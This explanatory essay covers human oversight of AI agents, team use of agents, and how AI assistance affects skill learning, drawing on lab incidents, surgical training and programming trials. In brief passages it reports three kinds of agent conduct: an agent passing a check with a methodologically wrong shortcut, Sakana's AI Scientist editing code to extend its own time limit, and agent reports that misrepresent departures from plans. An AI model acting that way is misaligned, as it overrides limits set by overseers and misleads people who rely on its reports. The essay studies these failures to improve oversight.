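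The agents ran analyses, calculated summary figures, drew graphs and updated files of results. The team repeated each task with different agents and prompts, then examined the outputs, traces and logs. Nobody watched the agents continuously, but the team's job was to find out how agents fail, so its members had more reason to read the logs than most people who use agents for other work.

Passi and Singh divide oversight into auditing after a run, monitoring during it and steering beforehand, and give an incident from the laboratory for each.

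### One fly in place of the group

In one task, the agent had to work out how fruit flies respond to a small light. Tracking software had estimated each fly's speed in every frame of a video. The agent was supposed to calculate each fly's average speed with the light on and with it off, then average the results over all the flies.

The agent's answer was close enough to the correct one to pass the team's automatic check. The team later reviewed the run and found that the agent had used one fly's data for the whole group. By chance, that fly's speeds were near the average. Ryo called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

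Suppose four flies speed up by 1, 3, 5 and 11 millimetres per second when the light comes on. The average is 5. An agent that uses only the third fly also gets 5, but its answer doesn't show that one fly hardly responded and another responded strongly. If it had picked the fourth fly, it would have reported 11.

The team could catch the shortcut because the records contained the agent's steps and the reviewers knew the laboratory's usual method. But such auditing can take a long time. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents had to find the two US cities farthest apart among those where presidents were born. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, someone would need half an hour to read them, and would still have to work out which messages mattered.

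### A graph of a walking fly

In the monitoring incident, Ryo used a graph to check an analysis of leg movements. The agent had to label each moment as "stance", when a leg is on the ground, or "swing", when it moves through the air. Ryo looked first at two lines showing the positions of the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates its legs, so one line should rise as the other falls. If they rise together, something has gone wrong before the labelling starts.

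The next step was to turn the positions into speeds and smooth out the noise. A dotted line on the graph marked 20 millimetres per second. The leg counted as on the ground below that speed and as moving above it. Ryo accepted that a trained classifier could also label the moments and take account of the fly's posture and the neighbouring frames. But the graph was an open tool, in that Ryo or anyone else who knew how a fly walks could see why a moment fell into one group or the other.

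Even so, the graph could look right when the labels were wrong. The programming language MATLAB numbers list items from 1, while Python starts from 0. If a MATLAB file records that a leg lifts in frame 4, a Python program that uses the number unchanged will mark the fifth frame. The program runs without errors and the legs still alternate, but every label is one frame late. To notice, someone would have to compare a label with the exact frame, or know that the agent had moved the data from one language to the other.

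Passi and Singh use this case to argue that people need a few well-chosen cues during a run, because they can't follow everything. The case is only partly an example of monitoring, since the laboratory had no display that tracked agents live. Such a display could include a graph like this one, but a biologist had to know which two lines to draw.

### How much to put in the prompt

The team also debated how much of the method to give the agent in advance. A minimal prompt stated the goal, the data and the desired output. A maximal prompt added intermediate steps, rules for the files and ready-made code snippets.

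Rachel worried that a maximal prompt could "smuggle a solution" into the test. If the prompt tells the agent to average each fly separately, the agent is less likely to use one fly for the whole group, but the team no longer learns whether the agent would have chosen the right method by itself. This matters less to a scientist who only wants a correct result. But other scientists probably won't write such detailed prompts, so the agent may do worse for them than it did in the test.

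In one small experiment, the maximal prompt used more tokens, the units of text that determine the price of a run, than the minimal prompt. Ryo had expected the minimal prompt to cost more because the agent would have to explore. The agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt.

Steering also includes setting limits on what an agent may do, but people can rely on a limit only if the agent can't change it. Passi and Singh recall a 2024 test of The AI Scientist, Sakana AI's system for automating research. When its experiments ran over the time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

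### Four components of effective oversight

According to Passi and Singh, a person needs four things to oversee an agent effectively:

- Knowledge is a realistic idea of what the agent can do and how it tends to fail.
- Observation means seeing enough of its actions, assumptions and intermediate results to interpret them.
- Control is the ability to direct the work, for example by restricting which tools and data the agent can use.
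- Intervention means stepping in to pause, redirect or undo the work in time.

The first two resemble Seifert and Hutchins's conditions of knowledge and access. The other two concern what a person can do after noticing an error. A plotter who doubts a bearing can ask for it again, but the user of an agent depends on the controls its maker provided.

The makers of the systems that Passi and Singh observed gave most attention to intervention, and sometimes to control. Passi and Singh point out that a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done. The developer at the online shop could have stopped the agent at any time but had no reason to, because the search result was hidden.

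A person who can stop an agent but knows little about its work can still be blamed when the work goes wrong. Passi and Singh describe this with the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone", named after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. They recommend that organisations decide in advance who may halt an agent, inspect its records or demand another run, and give those people time to do it.

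The incidents support the claim that a correct-looking output can hide a bad method. They come from one laboratory, and Passi and Singh don't report how often agents took such shortcuts. Nobody in the fieldwork tested whether a team with all four components catches more errors than one without them.

### What developers check before colleagues see the code

The 17 developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and Passi were usually the only people who could see how their agents had worked. Twelve worked for the same company as the researchers. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, when the developers mostly gave agents small tasks.

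The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, and most never deliberately read its reasoning. They reviewed its work afterwards, often with a spot check. One developer looked through the names and inputs of the new functions and asked the agent about any that seemed unnecessary. Another checked that the agent hadn't missed any important files.

Many participants relied on passing tests instead of reading the code. Some also treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done. This is risky when an agent departs from its plan, and its final report may not make the change clear. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the further agents strayed from their plan, the more their reports reflected the plan.

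One developer, however, read and approved every line. In meetings, colleagues deciding how to connect this developer's code to other parts of the system relied on the developer "knowing exactly how this code works". Reading every line doesn't guarantee that understanding. Another participant, who had released a feature in Go, a language they hadn't known a month earlier, had also reviewed every line and said the lines "looked legit".

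These two reviews may look the same to a colleague who receives the code, because each change comes with an experienced developer's approval. The colleague can read the code, but can't tell whether the developer understood it, trusted the tests or only glanced at a few names. A short note from the developer about what they checked would help, and would take much less time to read than the agent's session.

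A private session also separates people who could catch an error together. At the online shop, the developer had access to the search result, but the colleague who handles bills was the one who knew enough to question it. On the Navy ships, the shared circuit and the chart often gave the person with the right knowledge a chance to notice an error.

### Several people around one session

Some teams have tried working with an agent together. Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, followed a small scientific team that analysed biological data. Between March and June 2026, they interviewed four members, observed five working sessions and read some of the team's conversations with Microsoft's Copilot.

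Before an analysis, the team had the agent ask them questions one at a time. They gathered around the session, discussed each question and agreed on an answer. Once, three members each gave a different answer to the same question. They discovered this disagreement before the agent wrote any code. Members said these sessions gave them a clearer shared understanding of the work.

The software was designed for one person to be in charge. One member of the group could easily end up typing while the others commented aloud. The typist didn't enter every objection or side decision, so the agent received the agreed answer without some of the discussion behind it. People in the room had a wide horizon of observation, but the agent and colleagues who read the session later had only the text.

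The same gap appeared when one team member passed work to another. The code and analysis showed what the agent had produced, but often not why the team had wanted it that way. This made the work harder for the next person to continue, especially if they came from a different field.

Another approach is to put the agent where the team already talks. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026) describes an agent that took part in group chats, code repositories and shared documents at a large technology company. More than 20 teams used it over five months, and it wrote more than 11,000 responses, an average of roughly five per team per working day. That is few enough for colleagues to read.

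The company kept one-to-one chats with the agent out of the agent's context in group chats. This protects people who want to ask basic questions in private, but it can also keep useful corrections from the group. If a developer tells the agent in a one-to-one chat that invoice dates must start with the day, the agent won't have that message when a colleague asks about invoices in the group, unless somebody repeats it there.

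People may be more willing to share an agent than to give up control of their own work. Teams in *Collaborative Document Editing with Multiple Users and AI Agents* (2025) generally treated the agents and tasks they created in a document as a shared resource. But some wanted an agent's owner to have special rights over it, and one participant wanted each writer to keep their own style.

An agent in a group chat also needs to judge when to speak. In *Out of sync* (2026), a five-week study of teams with an AI teammate, the researchers first put rules for this in the agent's prompt. After the first session, they moved the rules to a separate program that decided when the agent should step in and indicated which rule applied. The Underground assistant made a similar judgement by noticing that the controller was on the telephone, but a program that reads only the chat can't detect when someone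 is on a call.

### What an agent can see of its colleagues

An agent also has a horizon of observation, but it consists mainly of the text and images that the scaffold supplies. The accounts department's unwritten agreement about invoice dates was outside that horizon, and the empty desk of a colleague who usually checks invoices but is on holiday would be too. A person in the same office might learn of both without asking.

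In *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) adapt three levels that researchers use to describe people's awareness of a situation into a theory of what an agent would need to be aware of. The agent would need to pick up relevant signals from the person, form a suitable representation of the task and the person's intentions, and anticipate what will happen next, including how the person will respond.

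In the online shop, the agent treated the task as a change to the sales export and evidently didn't anticipate that customers would receive invoices with the wrong date format. It had found the invoices in its search, so it could have asked about them even without knowing about the agreement.

Lou and colleagues suggest designing agents to report which inputs they are using, what they think the person wants and what they expect to happen. A developer who saw such a report might notice that it contained no rule about invoices. The paper presents no new data and considers only one person working with one agent, so it can't show whether these reports would help a larger team.

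Lindley and colleagues provide some evidence of what goes wrong when an agent works from incomplete information. They also studied seven members of a machine-learning research team, who agreed on priorities at regular meetings. Between meetings, members could believe they were pursuing the same goal while understanding it differently. Often only those who had attended remembered the reasons for decisions. Members said that agents made the problem worse by producing more code and analysis than any one person could understand, and nothing compared the agents' outputs with what the team intended.

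Recording every meeting doesn't solve this. Lindley and colleagues recorded theirs, and their shared workspace let people and agents consult goals, plans and meeting transcripts. The agents looked first at the written goals, but the team's thinking had often changed since somebody wrote them. The newer thinking might have been in the 186 meeting transcripts, or in private sessions with agents, which the workspace didn't include. The team also had trouble telling what an agent had in its context.

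So an agent can follow a written goal faithfully and still do work that the team no longer wants. *Distributed Cognition for AI-supported Remote Operations* gives a hypothetical example of a port scheduling system that keeps choosing a crane because it was reliable in the past, without accounting for its recent wear. The paper suggests letting operators see and correct the system's memory, and having the system propose old information to discard.

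Lindley and colleagues propose that shared records should show whether a goal or plan is still current, who accepts it and what has replaced it. The team should check again before an action that would be hard to undo or would spread a mistake to others. It would have been good to check before changing the shop's date function, because another department depended on it.

These proposals are theoretical, and the researchers haven't tested them in new work. Their findings about the three teams come from small studies. One was a study of their own team, and they used AI to help analyse the other two. The findings are still good examples of how information can fail to reach an agent, or reach it after the team has changed its mind.

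### More than a team can read

Even if every session were open to the whole team, colleagues would still need time to read them. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a developer in another study whose weekly output rose from a few hundred lines of code to between 10,000 and 20,000 after they began using agents. At 400 lines an hour, a colleague would need 25 to 50 hours to review one week of that developer's code. Another participant in the same study said the queue of changes was growing because agents wrote code faster than people could review it.

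There can be much more to read when agents communicate with each other. If a large group of agents exchanged 70,000 messages during a project, reading them at ten seconds each would take about 194 hours, or nearly five working weeks.

Five people could share the reading and finish in a week, but each would see only a fifth of the exchange. A message in one person's share might look harmless without the reply in somebody else's. They would need to tell one another what they had found, as the sailors on the bridge did, and to know which details a colleague might need.

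A team can also use programs to check the work and read only what the programs flag. In *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, where agents both wrote and reviewed the code, the person in charge added checks as failures exposed weaknesses. Such checks can run on every line, but they find only what somebody has thought to test for. The laboratory's check on the fruit-fly task tested the final number, so the agent that used one fly passed.

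## Learning the work: robotic surgery and a programming trial

Somebody has to know the work well enough to write such checks and judge what they flag. On the Navy ships, sailors gained that knowledge by doing each job before moving on to the next. If an agent does the junior jobs in a software team, new developers can still watch it or read its trace, but they may learn less that way. The ship studies don't show how much people learn from watching alone, because the sailors who overheard corrections were also taking bearings or keeping the log.

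### A resident's part in an operation

Hospitals faced a version of this problem when surgeons began operating with robots. Surgeons in training, called residents, traditionally learn by operating with a senior surgeon, the attending. They start with the easier parts and take on harder ones as they improve. For *Shadow Learning* (2018), Matt Beane, who studies workplace technology, compared how residents learned in open and robotic surgery.

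In *Learning to Work With Intelligent Machines*, Beane (2020) follows a senior resident, Kristen, through two prostate operations. In the open operation, she and the attending both have their hands in the patient. She leads while he guides her, and then he steps back. Within an hour and three quarters of bringing the patient in, she has finished, and a junior resident who was watching over her shoulder has done the last stitches.

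Six months later, Kristen and the attending sit at a console 15 feet (about 4.5 metres) from the patient, and he controls a robot with four arms. He can hold the tissue back and cut it by himself, so he does nearly all of the operation while she watches. She is unlikely to operate for more than 15 minutes in four hours. If she makes a mistake, he can take back control by tapping a screen.

The attending knows that Kristen needs practice, but also that she would be slower than him and make more mistakes. In open surgery he needed a second pair of hands, so her practice helped him operate. With the robot, letting her practise mostly slows him down. In an article for The Conversation, Beane reports that one resident told him losing control of the robot was like being sent to the corner in a dunce cap, "whereas in open surgery, you're still working".

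Beane spent two years observing open and robotic surgery at five sites, then drew on interviews about learning at 13 other leading US teaching hospitals. IEEE Spectrum's *Medical training in the robotics age leaves tomorrow's surgeons short on skills* (2022) reports that his fieldwork covered 94 operations and 478 hours. He found that the accepted way of training worked well in open surgery, but in robotic surgery it gave residents too small a role for most of them to learn.

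He told UC Santa Barbara, his university, that residents got "ten to twenty times less practice" with the robot. InsideHook's *Med Students Are Not Getting Trained Well in Robotic Surgery* reports his estimate that at most one in five residents at top institutions learned robotic surgery successfully. Yet all the residents could legally perform robotic operations after their training.

Beane based the estimate on observation and interviews and didn't test residents' skill. He also couldn't randomly assign them to one kind of surgery. Residents had to learn both kinds in the time available, and he thinks many mastered neither as a result, so the lack of practice at the controls wasn't the only obstacle. His fieldwork is about ten years old, and hospitals may have improved their training since.

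### How a few residents became competent

The residents who did learn robotic surgery bent or broke the rules in three ways, so Beane calls their approach shadow learning. Some concentrated on robotics while still in medical school, at the expense of their general training. Some spent hundreds of extra hours on simulators and recordings of operations, according to the Amara transcript of his talk. They also found ways to operate on patients with little supervision.

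Urology residents, for example, temporarily moved to departments where the attendings had less experience with robots. These attendings were less able to notice flaws in the residents' work. They also knew that experts had trained the residents, so they were more willing to let the residents operate and sometimes asked them for advice.

This arrangement gave residents practice by weakening the check on their mistakes. In his 2017 doctoral thesis, *Operating in the shadows*, Beane argues that each of the three methods helped residents progress but also harmed the profession in unintended ways. In his 2020 article, he warns against copying such methods uncritically, but recommends giving learners chances to struggle with difficult real work, not simulations.

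On a simulator, a resident can make decisions and mistakes without a patient, but this isn't the real work Beane has in mind. Recordings may teach more when the viewer has a task to do while watching. Some trainees made annotated recordings of expert operations to share with others. They had to sort what they saw into phases, techniques, kinds of failure and responses to surprises, and Beane thinks this helped them learn. But the successful residents also found time at the controls, so his study can't show how much they would have learned from recordings alone.

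### Seeing the whole operation and having a part in it

Kristen could watch the attending work for four hours, so his technique was well within her horizon of observation. But she made few decisions, so there was little for anyone to correct. A new bearing taker on a ship sees much less of the team's work but reports a number every three minutes, which someone may question.

Scrub technicians, who prepare patients and pass instruments, show that people can learn by watching. A surgeon at the robot's console sits facing away from the patient and may not know that one of the robot's arms has hit the patient's head until somebody speaks up. The technicians can see the patient, the robot and the surrounding staff. The best have paid careful attention during thousands of operations, and some residents ask them, instead of the attending surgeon, whether the pressure in the abdomen is unusual or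 when to clear away smoke.

People can learn what a normal operation looks like by observing many of them, which helps them notice when something is wrong. But the technicians also have a job in the operation, which gives them reasons to pay attention. Someone who recognises an unusual pressure may still not know which movement caused it or how to correct it.

In Seifert and Hutchins's terms, a wide view gives people access to errors and some expectation of what should happen. By doing the work, they also learn how particular errors come about, which they need to know to diagnose them. A new developer who reads an agent's trace every day might learn to recognise an ordinary run, but may have little idea where to look when a run goes wrong in an unfamiliar way.

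### Learning an unfamiliar library

Beane could only compare what hospitals were already doing. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned programmers to learn something new with or without an AI assistant. Tamkin works at Anthropic, and Shen did the research during a fellowship there.

The trial tested an assistant that answered requests, not an agent working alone. The assistant was a chat panel beside the code, based on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. It could see the participant's code and could write a complete solution, but only if asked.

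The 52 participants, 26 in each group, were freelance and professional programmers whom the researchers recruited online and paid $150 each. All had used the programming language Python for more than a year, and none had used Trio. Trio is a library (a collection of ready-made code) that lets a program do other work while it waits for something, such as data from a website.

Participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. In one, they wrote a timer that displayed each passing second while other parts of the program ran. In the other, they wrote code to fetch records and deal with any that were missing. Both groups had instructions and could search the web.

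They then took a 14-question quiz on Trio without using AI. It tested whether they could find faults in code, understand what code did and explain the ideas behind the library. The quiz didn't require them to write code, because Shen and Tamkin didn't want small slips in spelling or punctuation to affect the scores.

Keeping the second group from using AI was difficult. In the first trial run, 35 per cent of the group used it anyway, and in the next, about 25 per cent did despite a stricter warning. Shen and Tamkin therefore moved to another recruitment service and checked screen recordings.

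### Lower scores without a clear saving in time

The table compares the randomly assigned groups. The scores and times come from Anthropic's summary and its chart, and the other figures come from the paper.

| Result | With the assistant | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Average quiz score | 50% | 65% to 67% |
| Average time on the tasks | About 23 minutes | About 25 minutes |
| People who finished the second task | 26 of 26 | 22 of 26 |
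| Errors met while programming (median) | 1 | 3 |

Anthropic's text gives 67 per cent for the group without the assistant, while its chart shows about 65. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. If the assistant made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large in about one trial in a hundred. The gap is 0.74 standard deviations, so if the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the group without the assistant would outscore one from the group with it about seven times in ten.

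The difference in time could easily be due to chance. The 35-minute limit may also have made it look smaller, because four people without the assistant were still working when time ran out. Some people with the assistant lost up to 11 minutes writing requests to it.

The gap was widest on the questions about finding faults and narrowest on those about reading code. This comparison is also between the two randomly assigned groups, but Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned it in advance, so it needs confirmation. If the pattern holds, it is the most worrying part of the result for people who will have to check AI-written code.

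The researchers suspect that people without the assistant learned to find faults by making and fixing more errors. Fixing some of these errors required an understanding of Trio. For example, a program may set up a job but never wait for it to finish, and a programmer who sees a warning about this has to find out what waiting means in Trio. The trial shows that people with the assistant met fewer errors, but not that this caused their lower scores. The researchers could test that by giving some users of the assistant nearly correct code to repair.

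Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but 29 of the 52 had been coding for at least seven years. The trial is therefore better evidence about programmers learning a new tool than about people learning to program. Participants took the quiz straight after the tasks, so the trial doesn't show whether somebody who used Trio every day for the next month, with or without AI, would catch up.

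### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the people with the assistant into six patterns of use:

| What participants did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the assistant write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
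| Asked only about ideas and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had the assistant write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had the assistant check or fix their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

Participants in the first three patterns averaged about 69 per cent, and those in the last three about 33 per cent. So half of these participants scored about as well as the group without the assistant, and the other half accounted for the whole gap between the two groups.

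These are correlations, because participants chose how to use the assistant. Someone who already understood similar libraries could ask better questions and might have done well on the quiz anyway. The highest score comes from only two people. The table can't show that a person who handed over all the coding would have scored 86 per cent by asking a few questions afterwards.

People who typed out the assistant's code by hand took longer than those who pasted it, but scored about the same. People may therefore learn little from extra work unless it makes them think about what the code does.

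### A trial with a coding agent

Shen and Tamkin expected people to learn even less with agents, which require less of their users, but didn't test this. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues came closer to testing it in *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), where they randomly gave 54 computer science students one of two AI tools for building a small web game, a variant of tic-tac-toe on a 5-by-5 board.

One tool was an agent that edited the student's files and summarized what it had done. The student could accept or reject its changes. The other was a chatbot that couldn't see the files and gave at most five lines of general example code, so students had to write most of the game themselves. Both used the older model GPT-4.1. No students worked without AI, so the trial compares two kinds of AI help.

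Afterwards, the students answered 12 questions about their own game without looking at the full code. The questions tested whether they remembered what was in the code, knew what a piece of it was for, or could tell what would happen if it changed. They then had 20 minutes to add a new way of winning, coloured symbols and a reset button. Everyone used the restricted chatbot for this task, and no one had an agent.

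Students who used the agent built a more accurate game in less time but understood their code less well. The difference was more than 0.8 standard deviations, conventionally a large effect. They extended the game about as successfully as the other students. Balepur and colleagues found that the advantage of starting from better code and the disadvantage of knowing less about it roughly cancelled out. When the analysis controlled for the quality of the first version, students who had used the agent did worse at extending the game.

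The questions were about each student's own program, so they didn't measure how much the students had learned about web programming in general. A student could forget the names of the functions in a game and still be able to build another game. But someone who has to maintain or check a program needs to understand that particular program.

The first version of the game reflected students' existing skill only when they built it with the chatbot. With the agent, nearly everyone did well, whatever they had scored on an earlier test of web programming, but that score still predicted how well they understood the result. A teacher or manager who looked only at the finished games couldn't have told which students understood them.

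Students recognised that they understood less when they used the agent, but preferred it because it was fast and easy. One student rarely reviewed the agent's changes, despite expecting this to be "detrimental in the long run".

The students at least had to write requests and approve edits. There seems to be no published trial in which novices only watched an agent work and then did the same work without it. That would be the closest test of whether watching an agent can replace practice.

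### Finding errors in code written by someone else

Another experiment tested how well people find errors in code, a skill reviewers need directly. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, had 35 students, academics and professional developers solve one small programming task by hand, solve another with an AI chat assistant, and read the description of a third without solving it. Participants then searched a solution to each task, without help, for errors the researchers had planted, such as a plus sign changed to a minus.

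| Code | Planted errors found | Average time searching |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the participant | 88.5% | 2 minutes 3 seconds |
| Produced with the assistant | 80% | 2 minutes 33 seconds |
| New to the participant | 66.9% | 4 minutes 8 seconds |

Developers who review an agent's work are often in the position described in the last row: they know what the code is supposed to do but had no part in writing it. Participants missed a third of the errors in such code, nearly three times the share they missed in their own code. They also marked correct lines as wrong more often.

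Memory explains part of the difference. Participants said they had found 59 per cent of the errors in their own code by remembering the original, compared with 34 per cent of those in the assistant's code. Five also said they knew where to look because of mistakes they had made while programming, which fits Shen and Tamkin's explanation.

On these short tasks, the assistant saved participants about ten minutes of programming, and they spent only half a minute longer searching the code for errors. The balance could be different for a large program that someone has to maintain for years. It also depends on the errors they miss, because a single wrong invoice can outweigh the ten minutes saved.

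The evidence is mixed. Oertel and colleagues cite an experiment with 21 people that found no major difference in understanding between those who had AI and those who didn't. Another, with 15 people working on an existing program, found that AI improved their performance but did not change their understanding of the program. Experiments this small could easily miss a moderate effect.

### Where the next reviewers would come from

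On the Navy ships, most errors were noticed by someone who had already done the job in which they occurred. Even the evaluator, who only watched, was a qualified navigator. If agents take over the entry-level tasks, a company may still appoint people to a similar role, but newer appointees won't have had the practice that qualified the evaluator.

The shortage could take years to appear. Suppose a company has ten developers who can review an agent's work properly. Each year one leaves, and a junior developer who has done five years of hands-on work takes their place. The company then starts giving agents all the tasks that new recruits would have practised on, but lets its current juniors finish learning. It will still have ten good reviewers after five years. After ten years, if recruits can't learn enough in other ways, it will have five.

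Managers who rely on the usual signs of skill might not notice the change. In Balepur and colleagues' trial, using the agent masked differences in skill. In the hospitals, residents who had hardly operated the robot received the same permission to use it as those who had mastered it. A junior developer with five years' service and hundreds of approved changes could look as qualified as someone who had learned by writing the code.

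Beane describes an investment bank where this separation had begun. Callen Anthony of New York University found that junior analysts were collecting software-generated reports on companies and passing them to senior partners, who did the analysis. This saved the partners' time and kept inexperienced people away from difficult work, but the juniors no longer saw how the bank reached a valuation.

One group ignored the new arrangement, and its junior and senior members did the analysis together. They worked more slowly and introduced some mistakes that were hard to catch. But the juniors learned the whole process, and the group discovered that software packages the bank had treated as interchangeable sometimes gave valuations of the same company that differed by billions of dollars. Beane thinks this might never have been noticed if the juniors had only passed on the reports.

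The example shows how a person who handles both the inputs and the analysis can notice a problem they would miss if they did only one of those jobs. It doesn't show that hands-on training always reduces errors, since this group also made new ones.

### Learning by reviewing and asking questions

Junior developers could still learn from an agent by reviewing its work, much as Seifert and Hutchins thought novices on the ships learned by helping to find other people's errors. A developer who reviews ten changes a day may see more kinds of problems than one who writes a single change.

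The trials offer some support for this. The highest scorers in Shen and Tamkin's trial asked about code the assistant had written. In Balepur and colleagues' trial, the seven students who accepted the agent's changes file by file got 78 per cent of the questions right on average, compared with 62 per cent for the six who accepted changes automatically. But the seven also knew more web programming to begin with, and they still scored lower on average than the students who had used the chatbot.

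Asking the agent for explanations had less encouraging results. The six students who asked it to explain the code averaged 64 per cent, the lowest score of any group that Balepur and colleagues identified by type of request. Those who gave it technical instructions for writing the code averaged 74 per cent. The students who asked for explanations may already have been confused, or they may have read the explanations without thinking much about them. The groups are too small to tell.

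So reviewing may teach people, but no trial has randomly assigned some agent users to review carefully or ask questions and then compared their test results with those of other users. People would also have to stay attentive while reviewing, and attention fell in the small study of engineers working with Cline. In interviews with Oertel and colleagues, ten participants, one of whom described the process as "tests pass, zap, done", admitted to checking the assistant's code only superficially.

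A team could ask junior developers to do more than approve an agent's changes. Before the agent in the online shop changes the date function, a junior developer could search for every place that uses it, predict what the change will affect, and compare that prediction with the agent's search result. This would take a few minutes. The developer would either find the invoices or discover that they had missed them, and in both cases would have made a judgement that somebody could correct.

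Teams could also reserve some tasks for people to do by hand. Seven participants in Oertel and colleagues' study already avoided AI for hobby projects or when learning something new. An employer would have to pay for the extra time, much as the attending would have had to accept a slower operation. Anthropic and OpenAI offer learning modes meant to improve users' understanding, but Shen and Tamkin did not test them, and neither did Balepur and colleagues.

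### Whether reviewers will need the same skills

Some of the skills that people lose may no longer matter. Shen and Tamkin expect that programmers will need to remember the exact syntax of an instruction less often, since an assistant can supply it. They consider finding errors, reading code and understanding how a system works more important for supervising AI.

People also report learning new things with AI. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri (2026) surveyed 331 software developers at Microsoft about what AI let them do that they couldn't do before. The most common theme was doing familiar work faster (45 per cent), followed by doing work that had been beyond them (36.9 per cent) and doing new kinds of work, such as directing agents (12.4 per cent). Developers described learning new skills and writing down previously unrecorded knowledge for an AI to use.

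These reports come from people who already worked as developers, and a person can complete unfamiliar work without being able to do it alone afterwards. Choudhuri also argues that AI can supply skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work, so developers have to supply the judgement. It therefore matters where they will learn that judgement.

So far, the evidence suggests that ordinary programming skill still matters. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, advanced programmers fixed far more silent defects than beginners, while experience with agents had no clear effect. Oertel and colleagues found that participants who rated their general coding ability one point higher on a five-point scale took about 37 per cent less time to find each error. Self-rated experience with language models made no significant difference.

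These results come mostly from people who learned to program before agents were common. Future reviewers may develop other methods, and better checking programs could take over some of the work. Even then, a reviewer of the shop's date change would need to know that another part of the program might use the same function, though they may not need to remember the code that puts the year first.
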